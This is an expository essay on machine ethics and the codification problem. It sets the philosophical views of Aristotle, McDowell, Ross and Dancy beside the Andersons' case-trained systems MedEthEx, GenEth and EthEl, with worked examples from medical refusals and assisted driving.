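# Learning ethical principles from cases: rule induction, neural networks and the codification problem

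## The codification problem and what learning from cases is meant to solve

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to try to build programs that take moral considerations into account when they act or give advice. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 such systems, starting from a division that dates back to 2005. In a top-down system the programmer writes an ethical theory in as rules, in a bottom-up system the program learns from data, and a hybrid system combines the two. Learning from cases is a bottom-up approach, though it sometimes has an ethical theory underneath. A researcher describes situations, records what a competent judge thinks one ought to do in each, and has a program look for what connects the descriptions with the verdicts. GenEth, by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, produces written principles from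 cases, while Marcello Guarini's neural networks classify cases without producing written principles.

The detour through cases has a motive. Moral rules are hard to write, and some philosophers think that nobody could ever finish writing them.

### A patient refuses treatment

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) examine a dilemma from ordinary medical practice. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health care professional, such as a nurse, has recommended, she can accept the refusal as final or try again to change his mind. In one case, the patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure his infection because a long-standing religious belief forbids him to take medications. Without the antibiotic, he will probably die. Anderson and colleagues hold that the nurse should accept his refusal because the decision concerns his own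 body and is fully his own.

A first rule might be to accept a competent adult's refusal. But a patient might refuse the same antibiotic because he has confused it with another drug that once made him ill. Hardly anyone would want the nurse to accept that refusal, so the rule needs an exception for misunderstandings. It also needs exceptions for patients who are under pressure from their family, who cannot pay, or who are in so much pain that they just want everyone to leave the room. Anderson and colleagues group such exceptions under three conditions. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands his situation and the likely consequences well enough, if he is sufficiently free of external constraints such as pressure or lack of money, and if he is sufficiently free of internal ones such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears.

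"Accept a fully autonomous refusal" is much better than the first attempt. But most of the difficulty is now in deciding what "sufficiently" means, and the nurse still has no rule for refusals that are only partly autonomous. In those cases, the stakes seem to matter. A slightly muddled refusal of the antibiotic surely warrants a second conversation, while an equally muddled refusal of a vitamin pill may not. According to *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies*, competent patients in the United States have a legal right to refuse most treatment, even for frivolous reasons. That settles whether anyone may force the drug on him, but not whether the nurse ought to talk to him again.

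Bioethicists call this kind of repair specification, which Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, traces to the philosopher Henry Richardson. It means adding clauses to a general norm about what, when, by whom and by what means, until it is obvious what to do in a given context. When a patient refuses treatment, the norm of respecting autonomy would get clauses about the patient's competence, and the norm of doing good would get clauses about how likely and how large the benefit is. Furlan doubts that the process ever ends.

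Even with a finished list of clauses, somebody would still have to judge whether the words in them apply to a given case, and some cases would be doubtful. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of rules. Väyrynen (2018), in *Reasons and Moral Principles*, repeats Hart's example of the rule "No vehicles in the park", which leaves it unclear whether a Jeep may stand there as a war memorial. Adding a clause about memorials would create new doubtful cases, because somebody would then have to judge what counts as a memorial.

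The *codification problem* is the difficulty, or the impossibility, of capturing in a finite set of rules the judgments that a morally competent person makes case by case. If such rules exist but people have failed to articulate them, a learning program might find them; otherwise, it can at best find something that works most of the time.

### Aristotle and McDowell

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that all law is universal, but that no universal statement is correct for some matters, so the legislator settles for what holds for the most part. He blames neither the legislator nor the law for the resulting errors, because human affairs are themselves irregular. His remedy is equity, which means deciding a case the legislator did not foresee as the legislator would have decided it had he been present. Aristotle compares such a decision to the lead ruler used by builders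 on Lesbos, which bends to the shape of the stone. In Book 2 he makes the stronger claim that particular cases fall under no skill or set of rules, and that people must consider for themselves what suits the situation, as doctors and navigators do.

Aristotle's passage on equity can be read modestly. He adds that the legislator would have put the correction into his law if he had known of the case, which suggests that each correction could become a new clause and that the code is incomplete only because some cases have not yet come up. John McDowell defends the stronger claim that ethics cannot be fully codified.

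In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) doubts that the judgements of a kind person, someone who reliably notices what a situation requires of her, can be explained as deductions. Such a deduction would apply a universal premise (one must accept every fully autonomous refusal) to a particular fact (this refusal is fully autonomous). This explanation works only if her whole outlook can be stated in such premises, and McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult outlook can be. However carefully she drew up her code, cases would turn up "in which a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This could happen even if she hadn't changed her mind, because no formula could have captured her view in the first place.

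This is an appeal to experience, and a reader who still hopes to write better rules can dismiss it. McDowell mostly tries to remove a prejudice that makes the claim hard to accept, the idea that a person who follows no formula cannot be judging consistently. He borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers did not rule this out, because any finite series of correct answers is compatible with a later divergence. People are nevertheless confident that their neighbours will not do it. McDowell thinks they are right to be, but that their confidence rests on a shared human life, including a shared sense of what is similar to what, and that imagining a formula working mechanically in the neighbour's head adds nothing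 to it. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, ethics is no worse off for depending on it openly.

McDowell then discusses teaching, which bears directly on learning from cases, though he is not writing about machines. A teacher tells or shows a pupil what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, and the pupil goes on to new instances correctly. Assuming that the pupil has extracted a universal formula from the instances makes this harder to understand, because the pupil would have had to guess a formula that the teacher herself cannot state. McDowell instead holds that the instruction alters the pupil's sensitivity to similarities between situations, against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life.

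If McDowell is right, cases can teach what rules cannot, but the pupil already has the background. A program lacks that background unless somebody supplies it in some form. It has its training cases and its *inductive bias*, the assumptions it uses to choose among the many rules that fit those cases equally well.

Furlan argues that codification is impossible, not just laborious, partly because there are potentially infinitely many non-moral facts and arrangements of them. Any of these might change how much a consideration counts, so nobody may simply assume that a finite principle covers them all. This argument seems weaker than it looks, because a very short rule such as "add 2" covers infinitely many numbers. Furlan also discusses a further claim that does exclude a short rule, namely that the moral is "shapeless" with respect to the non-moral. On this view, no non-moral property or fixed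 set of them is common to all kind acts, so someone who lacked the concept of kindness could not pick out the kind acts by any pattern in the non-moral facts. Generalists, who believe in moral principles, tend to answer that the detailed principles do not exist yet and that people will eventually work them out. The rules that people have managed to write so far cannot settle this dispute.

### Ross's duties and the missing ranking

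Half a century earlier, W. D. Ross had proposed something in between. *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930) accepts general principles but makes them weaker than rules. If someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way could help the victims of an accident, they should break the promise, but it still matters. Ross calls keeping it a *prima facie duty*. An act has this status when it is of a kind, such as promise-keeping, that would make it a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. His list, which he does not claim is complete, contains fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not injuring others). Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook shaped modern bioethics, took over beneficence, non-maleficence and justice and added respect for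 autonomy. With these principles, the nurse can at least name the considerations on each side.

They do not tell her which way to go. When duties conflict, Ross advises studying the situation until one forms the considered opinion, and it is never more than an opinion, that one duty is more pressing. He holds that "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" about the act as a whole from the general duties. He compares this to judging a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others, where nobody deduces the poem's overall beauty from a list of those respects.

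Ross does hint at an order among duties. He holds that not harming is more binding than doing good, and that promises normally come before benevolence unless the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. Furlan reports that David McNaughton reads this as a failed attempt at a ranking. In any case, the reader still has to judge what counts as "very great" or "comparatively trivial", just as the nurse had to judge what counted as "sufficiently".

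Ross's account of how people come to know the duties resembles machine learning from examples. A person first sees that a particular act, which would keep a particular promise, is prima facie right. After several such acts, a mature person grasps the general duty to keep promises, much as a child grasps from examples with matches and balls that two and two make four. On this account, people learn from cases what the duties are, but never a formula for weighing them.

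Anderson and colleagues want that formula. They complain that a theory which leaves conflicts to intuition lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing, and they propose to extract a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists agree. But Ross denied that there is such a procedure, so they must assume that he was wrong, at least within some narrow type of dilemma.

Formal logic does not close the gap either. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. In its standard system, where O(p) means "it ought to be that p", O(p) and O(if p then q) together yield O(q). So if the nurse ought to accept the refusal, and it ought to be that she records it if she accepts it, then she ought to record it. This helps in working out what a set of rules implies, but the first obligation has to come from outside the logic. When two obligations conflict, the standard system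 yields a contradiction instead of a verdict. Logicians have devised systems that avoid this by ranking the rules, but someone has to supply the priorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) notes that these are unlikely to cover every contingency. Learning from judged cases might supply the obligations or priorities that the logician otherwise has to assume.

### Cases, features and standards

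A *case* is a described situation with its possible actions, such as the patient's refusal of an antibiotic, with the options of accepting the refusal or trying again. The patient's hesitant tone of voice is part of the case only if the description includes it. A *feature* is an aspect of an action that someone takes to matter morally, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A *case judgement* is a verdict on a case, which the program uses as a label to learn from. A case with its judgement is a *training case* if the researcher gives it to the program for learning, and a *test case* if the researcher holds it back to check the result.

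The program might learn a standard from the cases, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. A *total standard* is an exceptionless rule that, together with the facts, determines a verdict. One example is the utilitarian principle that right actions are those that maximise general happiness (Väyrynen calls such principles "overall"). A *contributory standard*, such as one of Ross's duties, is a rule on which a feature counts for or against an action, though other features may outweigh it.

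*Generalists* hold that moral judgement needs or rests on principles, and *particularists* deny both. Väyrynen treats each position as a family of views and places the older dispute within generalism, where Kant and Mill believed in total standards and Ross only in contributory ones. Particularists reject both kinds of standard. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one context can even count against it in another. McDowell's argument about universal premises is aimed at total standards, but he also has doubts about weighing reasons. To a courageous person, he thinks, the danger is for the moment no reason at all to hold back, rather than a reason outweighed by a better one.

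### Two kinds of learner

Some programs return a readable rule. Anderson and colleagues use *inductive logic programming* (ILP). The program receives positive and negative examples of a relation, here "this action is ethically preferable to that one", and searches for explicit logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The resulting rule might be "trying again to persuade the patient is preferable if accepting the refusal would allow severe harm and the refusal is not fully autonomous". An ethicist can disagree with this rule and think up a patient for whom it gives the wrong answer.

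A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. The researcher enters a case as a row of numbers. The units multiply these by the weights, add up the results and pass them on, until the network produces an output such as "permissible" or "impermissible". During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the output with the judgement given for the case and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained network can then classify cases that were not in its training data. What it has learned is spread over the weights rather than stated in a sentence, so someone has to investigate the network from outside to find out whether it amounts to a principle.

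The readable rule loosely fits the generalist's view, and the network loosely resembles McDowell's pupil, who judges new cases correctly without a formula. The resemblance is limited because a network is also finite and computes its answers by fixed operations, and because someone has already chosen which features of a case its numerical input describes.

We can judge how much of the codification problem either kind of learner has removed by asking what people must still decide. Before learning begins, people choose the cases, the features, how finely to measure those features and whose verdicts to trust. During learning, the program relies on their choices about what form a rule may take and what happens when two judgements conflict. Afterwards, a nurse must describe a new patient in the program's terms and notice if those terms do not fit him.

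## The view that ethicists' judgements contain a principle a machine can extract

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher who specialises in applied ethics, think that the principle behind good moral judgements can often be found in the judgements themselves. Ethicists agree on what to do in many cases, even where nobody has written down the principle their verdicts follow. A program could therefore infer the principle by comparing the cases. A machine with an explicit principle could act on it and cite it when asked for a reason.

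Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, concede that ethicists do not agree about everything. But they expect agreement in areas such as health care, assisted driving and search and rescue, partly because people are more likely to agree on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine decide. The range of decisions they would leave to machines therefore depends on how much ethicists agree, which is open to dispute.

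Their procedure comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases, and repeating this until the principle agrees with intuition. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, the Andersons say this inspired their approach to what they call the "decision principle problem": Ross gave no principle for deciding what to do when duties conflict.

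### Four patients and eighteen combinations

Anderson and colleagues first tried this with MedEthEx, a program that advises on the nurse's dilemma about a refused treatment. It uses three duties: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. An ethicist scores how far each of the two possible actions satisfies or violates each duty. For non-maleficence, −2 means that the action will probably lead to severe preventable harm, and +2 means that it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence is scored the same way for the patient's quality of life. Respect for autonomy takes only three values here: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the nurse does not believe is fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that the nurse believes is fully autonomous.

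The harm at stake can be absent, some or severe, the benefit can be absent, some or large, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. This gives 18 combinations, and the program received four of them as training cases. One is the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of his religion, where the nurse should accept. Another patient refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a passing virus, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His refusal is not fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the doctor should accept it too. A third has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The fourth refuses simple and safe surgery on a large facial growth that has damaged his career and social life, and the doctor believes that he refuses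 because of depression. In the last two cases the doctor should try again.

The program works with *duty differentials*, the better action's score on each duty minus the worse action's score. For the antibiotic, the scores on the three duties are −2, −2 and +2 for accepting and +2, +2 and −1 for trying again, so the differentials are −4, −4 and +3.

| Refused treatment | Better action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
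|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Symptom relief | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Facial surgery | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and turns each row into a negative example, since the worse action is not preferable to the better one. The program then uses ILP to search for clauses that set lower bounds on the differentials. It found four. One action is preferable to another if

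- autonomy is at least 3; or
- non-maleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1; or
- non-maleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2; or
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

In this dilemma, only accepting the refusal can satisfy the first two clauses, and only trying again can satisfy the last two. The principle is that a health care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to any harm or a severe loss of benefit. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, write that to their knowledge nobody had stated this principle before.

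The Andersons also report that the principle gives the correct answer for the other 14 combinations. The correct answers came from a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The Andersons assumed that bioethicists in general would agree, and they had planned but not yet run a test with outside ethicists.

Twelve of the 14 combinations follow from the judgements about the four patients if we assume that an action which is better than another stays better when it gains on some duty and loses on none. Anderson and colleagues call this inference common sense, although holists about reasons would reject it. If the nurse should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, she should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight combinations. The same reasoning from the other three patients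 settles four more. The assumption does not settle the last two, in which the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean some harm or severe harm, but no loss in quality of life.

The program had to extrapolate for these two cases. Its learning algorithm is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible, so it left beneficence out of the third clause, which therefore recommends trying again in both. A clause that required both harm and a lost benefit would have fitted the chemotherapy case equally well.

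This small gap matters because Anderson and colleagues present the learned principle as support for Ross's view that violations of non-maleficence weigh more than violations of beneficence. None of the four patients stood to suffer harm without also losing a benefit. All four verdicts would also fit a rule that treats harm and lost benefit exactly alike, and requires the doctor to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous once the two differentials in favour of trying again add up to at least 4. The asymmetry therefore came from the algorithm's bias, not from the training cases. The evidence for it is that the ethicists also favoured trying again in the two combinations that the program had to guess.

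### How GenEth describes a dilemma

Unlike MedEthEx, which had its three duties and their scores from the start, GenEth is a more general program that begins with no duties. An ethicist enters a type of dilemma with two possible actions, then adds cases one at a time, stating which action is preferable in each case and which features matter.

GenEth records the degree to which each feature of an action is present as a positive integer, and the degree to which it is absent as a negative one. Each feature has a corresponding duty, either to maximise it, as with respect for autonomy, or to minimise it, as with harm. GenEth infers which duty applies from the verdict. If the feature is present in the preferable action or absent from the other, the duty is to maximise it, and if the reverse is true, to minimise it. The degree to which an action satisfies a duty to maximise is the degree of the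 feature, while for a duty to minimise the sign changes. An action that involves harm to degree 2 therefore scores −2 on the duty to minimise harm.

An action is then a tuple, an ordered list of such numbers, one for each duty. Anderson and Anderson hold that nothing else about the action matters ethically. A case is the tuple of duty differentials between the two actions, and the mirror image of every case again serves as a negative example.

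The principle p(a₁, a₂), which is true when action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂, always has this form:

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here Δd₁ is the differential for the first duty, n is the number of duties, m is the number of alternatives, and each v is a lower bound the program has to find. An action is preferable if it meets all the bounds in at least one alternative. Since there are only lower bounds, doing better on a duty can never make an action less preferable. This means the format builds in the "common sense" inference from MedEthEx, whatever the cases are.

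GenEth starts with a principle whose bounds are all at their lowest possible values, so it is true of any pair of actions in either order. It raises the bounds step by step until the principle covers no negative cases. If this excludes any positive cases, GenEth adds an alternative with its bounds at the minimum and raises them until the alternative covers at least one of the missing positive cases and no negative ones. It continues until the principle covers all the positive cases. The Andersons call the result a most general specification, because it excludes no more than the training cases require. When two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, no principle can fit both verdicts, and the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer scale.

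### Should the car take over?

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate GenEth on a dilemma in assisted driving: whether an automatic system should take control when a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. In 2014 they described the necessary technology as just beyond what was possible. The system has a duty to maximise all five of the example's features: prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to persons.

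In the first case there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another lane, which is clear. The system should leave him alone. Whether or not it takes control, the ethicist scores prevention of collision as 1 and staying in lane as −1. The two actions differ only in respect for autonomy, which is −1 for taking control and 1 for not doing so. The first three differentials are (0, 0, 2), and the mirror image is (0, 0, −2). (Speed and harm have not come up yet.)

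All bounds start at −2. Raising the bound for autonomy by a single step, to −1, is enough to exclude the mirror image, so GenEth stops there with the principle

- Δ autonomy ≥ −1.

This has almost no ethical content, because it makes an action preferable to any other unless it is two points worse for the driver's autonomy.

The second case is a driver who keeps drifting in and out of his lane with nothing ahead of him. Here the system should take control, which gains 2 on staying in lane and loses 2 on autonomy, so the case is (0, 2, −2). The principle from the first case gets this exactly wrong. It does not cover the new case, because −2 is below the bound for autonomy, and it does cover the mirror image, (0, −2, 2). GenEth excludes the mirror image by also requiring that staying in lane be at least −1, and it covers the drifting driver with a second alternative:

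- Δ staying in lane ≥ −1 and Δ autonomy ≥ −1; or
- Δ staying in lane ≥ 1.

The system now follows the driver's choices unless intervening would better keep the car in its lane. The full set of cases follows, where each differential is again the better action minus the worse one.

| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
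| Driver drifts in and out of the lane | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Driver does not brake for a person ahead | take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

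The hospital case introduces the speed limit and harm to persons, but the principle already covers it. The principle changes with the bale of hay case, in which the driver is alone and cannot change lanes, and the vehicle behind will run into him if he brakes suddenly. The scores suggest that the system should drive on into the hay, since taking control scores −1 on prevention of collision but +2 on prevention of harm. The ethicist widens the scales for both features to fit these scores. GenEth then adds a third alternative, that prevention of collision be at least 1, and tightens the alternative about autonomy so that it no longer allows a loss of 4 on harm.

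After all six cases, one action is preferable to another if

1. Δ staying in lane ≥ 1; or
2. Δ prevention of collision ≥ 1; or
3. Δ prevention of harm ≥ 1; or
4. Δ keeping within the speed limit ≥ 1 and Δ prevention of harm ≥ −1; or
5. Δ staying in lane, Δ autonomy, Δ keeping within the speed limit and Δ prevention of harm are all ≥ −1.

The two speeding drivers can be used to check the principle. When the driver has no apparent reason for speeding, the differentials for taking control over leaving the driver alone are (0, 0, −2, 4, 0). Alternatives 1 to 3 fail because each requires a value of at least 1 where the differential is 0. Alternative 4 holds, since 4 is at least 1 and 0 is at least −1, so taking control is preferable. In the opposite order the differentials are (0, 0, 2, −4, 0), and all five alternatives fail, the last one because of the −4, so leaving this driver alone is not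 preferable.

For the driver on the way to the hospital, taking control has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 2, −2). It does better on the speed limit, so the first half of alternative 4 holds, but the second half fails because −2 on harm is below −1. Alternative 5 fails too. Leaving him alone has the differentials (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) and satisfies alternative 3. The principle therefore distinguishes the two drivers by the harm a delay might do to the passenger. Without the condition on harm in alternative 4, the principle would rank each action above the other.

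Anderson and Anderson summarize the principle by saying that staying in one's lane is important, that the system should avoid collisions and harm to persons, and that it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They admit that six cases do not cover everything an assisted driving system would have to do. Autonomy has a smaller role than their summary of the domain might suggest. It appears only in alternative 5, so the driver's choice decides only when little else is at stake.

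GenEth has also produced principles for reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, and search and rescue. The Andersons later compared its answers in all four domains with those of five ethicists.

### From a ranking to an obligation

So far the principle only compares two actions, but a machine usually has to determine which of several actions it ought to take. Anderson and Anderson propose using the principle to sort them. The principle should define a transitive relation, which means that if one action is preferable to a second and the second to a third, the first is preferable to the third. A machine can then sort any list of actions into groups ranked from best to worst, with equally good actions in the same group.

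Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, describe the remaining steps. Whenever the machine has to choose, it computes the current score of every ethically significant action on every duty. It then sorts the actions, takes one from the top group as its goal, and carries it out through smaller movements that have no ethical significance of their own. The machine ought to do the top action or, if several are in the top group, any one of them.

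On this view, a great many choices are ethical. Even staying fully awake instead of going into a sleep state uses energy and shortens a machine's life, so the machine should weigh it against everything else. The principle is also meant to select the best action, whereas many safety measures only forbid bad ones. A machine that follows it could therefore help someone without being told to. However, this leaves no room for actions that are good but optional, because the machine must do whatever ranks highest. This may be less of a worry for a machine than for a person, who can reasonably object to a theory that leaves her no time for herself.

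The scheme avoids some difficulties of deontic logic. Two duties can favour opposite actions without contradiction, because neither is an obligation by itself. But the sorting works only if the learned relation is transitive and never holds in both directions, and fitting the training cases does not guarantee this.

### Why the principle should be explicit

A machine could also behave well without any principle of its own. The Andersons' 2007 article uses a distinction from the philosopher James Moor. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designer has built it to avoid wrongdoing, just as a car can be built so that it cannot exceed a certain speed. An *explicit ethical agent*, the kind the Andersons want, works out the best action from ethical principles that it represents internally.

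One practical reason they give is that designers cannot foresee every situation, and a list of the right action for each would be far too long. The features that make actions better or worse are probably few, and a principle stated in terms of them applies to situations that nobody has listed. Anderson's *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the program, adds that explicit principles give people a way to manage behaviour they did not anticipate.

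Their other reason is that a principle lets a machine justify what it does. The 2007 article cites Kant, who valued acting from a sense of duty above merely doing what duty happens to require. On this view, people will not accept a machine as an ethical agent if it gives the right answers but cannot appeal to a principle. GenEth keeps the information needed for such a justification. If the system takes control from a speeding driver and he wants to know why, it can report that alternative 4 applied, and the program can trace alternative 4 back to the case of a driver who greatly exceeded the limit for no apparent reason. The driver therefore gets both a general reason and a precedent on which ethicists have agreed.

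The first of two problems with this is that parts of the ground may come from the algorithm rather than from any ethicist. Alternative 4 allows the system to take control even if this is one point worse for preventing harm to persons. No ethicist endorsed that, because the actions did not differ by one point on harm in any of the six cases. The bound is −1 because the hospital case ruled out −2 and GenEth stops raising a bound as soon as it can. In the Andersons' defence, the driver or an ethicist can see the −1 and object to it. The ethicist can then enter a case that forces the bound up, and GenEth's help system suggests what kinds of case might refine the principle.

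Second, giving reasons may not require a principle. If McDowell's kind person is asked why she tried again with a patient, she can point out that he had confused two drugs. This is a good justification even if she does not derive it from a rule that covers all patients. The Andersons could reply that people accept such reasons from one another because they share a background, and that they do not yet have grounds to trust a machine in the same way.

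It is also easy to build a machine that follows an explicit principle if any principle will do. The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. According to Anderson and colleagues, the user enters how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this is, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone affected and recommends the action with the highest total. This method is consistent, complete and practical, which are three of the four qualities they require of an ethical theory. The fourth is agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists, which they think utilitarianism lacks because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Learning the principle from ethicists' verdicts is meant to produce one that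 is as explicit as Jeremy's but agrees with those intuitions.

### Weights, trees and support vector machines

Inductive logic programming is an unusual choice for this. A simpler method would give each duty a weight, multiply each differential by the weight of its duty, add up the results and choose the action with the positive total. Anderson and Anderson report that they had already proved formally that such linear weights cannot capture the relations between duties.

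The MedEthEx patients show why. Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The doctor should try again with the chemotherapy patient, which requires 2n + 2b > 2a, and therefore 4n + 4b > 4a. The nurse should accept a patient's refusal of the antibiotic on religious grounds, which requires 3a > 4n + 4b. Together these give 3a > 4a, which is possible only if a is negative, so that respecting a patient's autonomy would count against an action. The other two patients rule this out, because the one with the virus requires a > b, the one with the facial growth requires 2b > a, and no negative a satisfies both.

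The proof is correct, but it depends on the scores. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal gets +2 and accepting a less autonomous one gets +1, which makes the first only slightly more respectful than the second. In the verdicts, however, full autonomy is nearly decisive. If the ethicist had scored accepting a fully autonomous refusal as +9, weights of 1.5 for non-maleficence, 0.75 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The relation between duties looks complicated partly because of how people numbered them. This counts in favour of the Andersons' method, because their lower bounds are much less sensitive to such choices. With +9 in place of +2, the clause requiring at least 3 on autonomy would still cover exactly the same patients.

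A decision tree, which classifies a case by a series of tests on its features, can handle non-linear relations and is readable. The Andersons tried one on the six driving cases. They report that its rule was harder to understand than GenEth's principle and covered fewer cases outside the training set, whichever method they used to choose the tests. But wider coverage means that the program classifies more cases that nobody has judged, and whether this is good depends on how often it is right.

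A support vector machine separates two classes of example with a boundary that can be curved. Anderson and Anderson accept that this works for non-linear data, but consider the explanatory power of the resulting models "next to nil". Researchers can try to extract rules from such a model afterwards. In 2014 the Andersons objected that the extracted rules may overlap or leave gaps, or that the extraction may use up training cases, and ethicists agree on few cases. Researchers have since developed many more tools for explaining opaque classifiers, so the objection about scarce cases has held up better, at least if the verdicts must come from trained ethicists.

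ILP is also limited here because GenEth describes cases by a fixed list of attributes. As the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan had pointed out, rules can then refer only to those attributes. The Andersons reply that their list is not fixed, since the set of features and their ranges can grow or shrink with the cases. They also deny that ethical principles need to describe more complicated relations between features. They say that time and probability matter only as "meta-features" that affect the value of a feature, so another part of the system should deal with them before the principle applies. In the hay bale case, for example, something other than the principle has to estimate how likely the vehicle behind is to hit the car. This keeps the principle short but moves much of the judgement to whatever sets the values.

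### Robots that remind patients

The 2007 article describes EthEl, a program that applies the principle from MedEthEx to reminding old people to take their medication. The duties are the same, but notifying an overseer, usually a doctor, replaces trying again. Unlike MedEthEx, which gives advice, EthEl issues the reminder or notification itself.

In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe programming such a principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find and walk to a patient, bring medication, talk to the patient and e-mail the overseer. As far as the Andersons knew, Nao was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

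The robot's scores change over time. The overseer enters when the patient should take the drug, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, how many hours that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit to expect from the drug, and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit. The robot uses these numbers to compute how far each action satisfies or violates its three duties at any moment. If a missed painkiller would cause considerable pain only after several hours, there is hardly any reason at first to disturb the patient. As the hours pass, not reminding him scores worse, until the principle favors reminding him. If he ignores the reminder, the same calculation determines when to contact the overseer.

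The principle that the 2010 article gives for the robot omits MedEthEx's condition that the patient's refusal not be fully autonomous. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, but so is the man in MedEthEx's first training case, who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. The robot would challenge him if it followed its principle as stated. None of the overseer's five inputs concerns the patient's reasons, so the robot could not distinguish him from someone who is confused about the drug.

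This is less serious than it might seem, because the robot's strongest action is to inform a doctor, who can then ask the patient why he refuses. But the doctor then has to judge whether the refusal is fully autonomous, as the user of MedEthEx did.

In their 2015 paper, the Andersons imagine a more capable EthEl spending a working day in an assisted living facility. It charges its batteries, goes round offering help and fetches a nurse for a resident in distress. It also reminds another resident to take a drug that would make him more comfortable, but he is in a conversation and wants to take it later. The robot accepts this because respect for his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the drug, so when he ignores the robot again, it informs a nurse. Because the story is an illustration rather than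 a trial, nobody has to settle how a robot would recognise distress or what score distress should get.

The later publications develop the programme in the same direction. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents virtual and physical robots that follow the 2015 scheme. *GenEth* (2018), a 21-page journal version of the nine-page conference paper, appeared in the robotics journal *Paladyn*. It restates the thesis that explicit principles, determined through a consensus of ethicists, should guide the ethically significant behaviour of autonomous systems, and again predicts that such a consensus will emerge in many of the areas where people deploy these systems. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists newer projects on how a value-driven agent can explain itself and on using public opinion in policy decisions.

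Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich also took up the idea of a medical advisor. In *METHAD*, they developed an algorithm that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions, whereas MedEthEx dealt with only one. They note that artificial intelligence already helps health care staff with several tasks, but that nobody has yet handed it ethical decisions.

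## The view that moral competence needs no principles

The Andersons assume that a good judge's verdicts follow a principle, even if she has never put it into words. The particularist Jonathan Dancy thinks she can judge well without one. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, he suggests that the strongest defensible version of the view allows for some true moral principles but denies that rational moral thought depends on there being enough of them. On this view, principles are crutches that a morally sensitive person doesn't need and that may even lead her into error.

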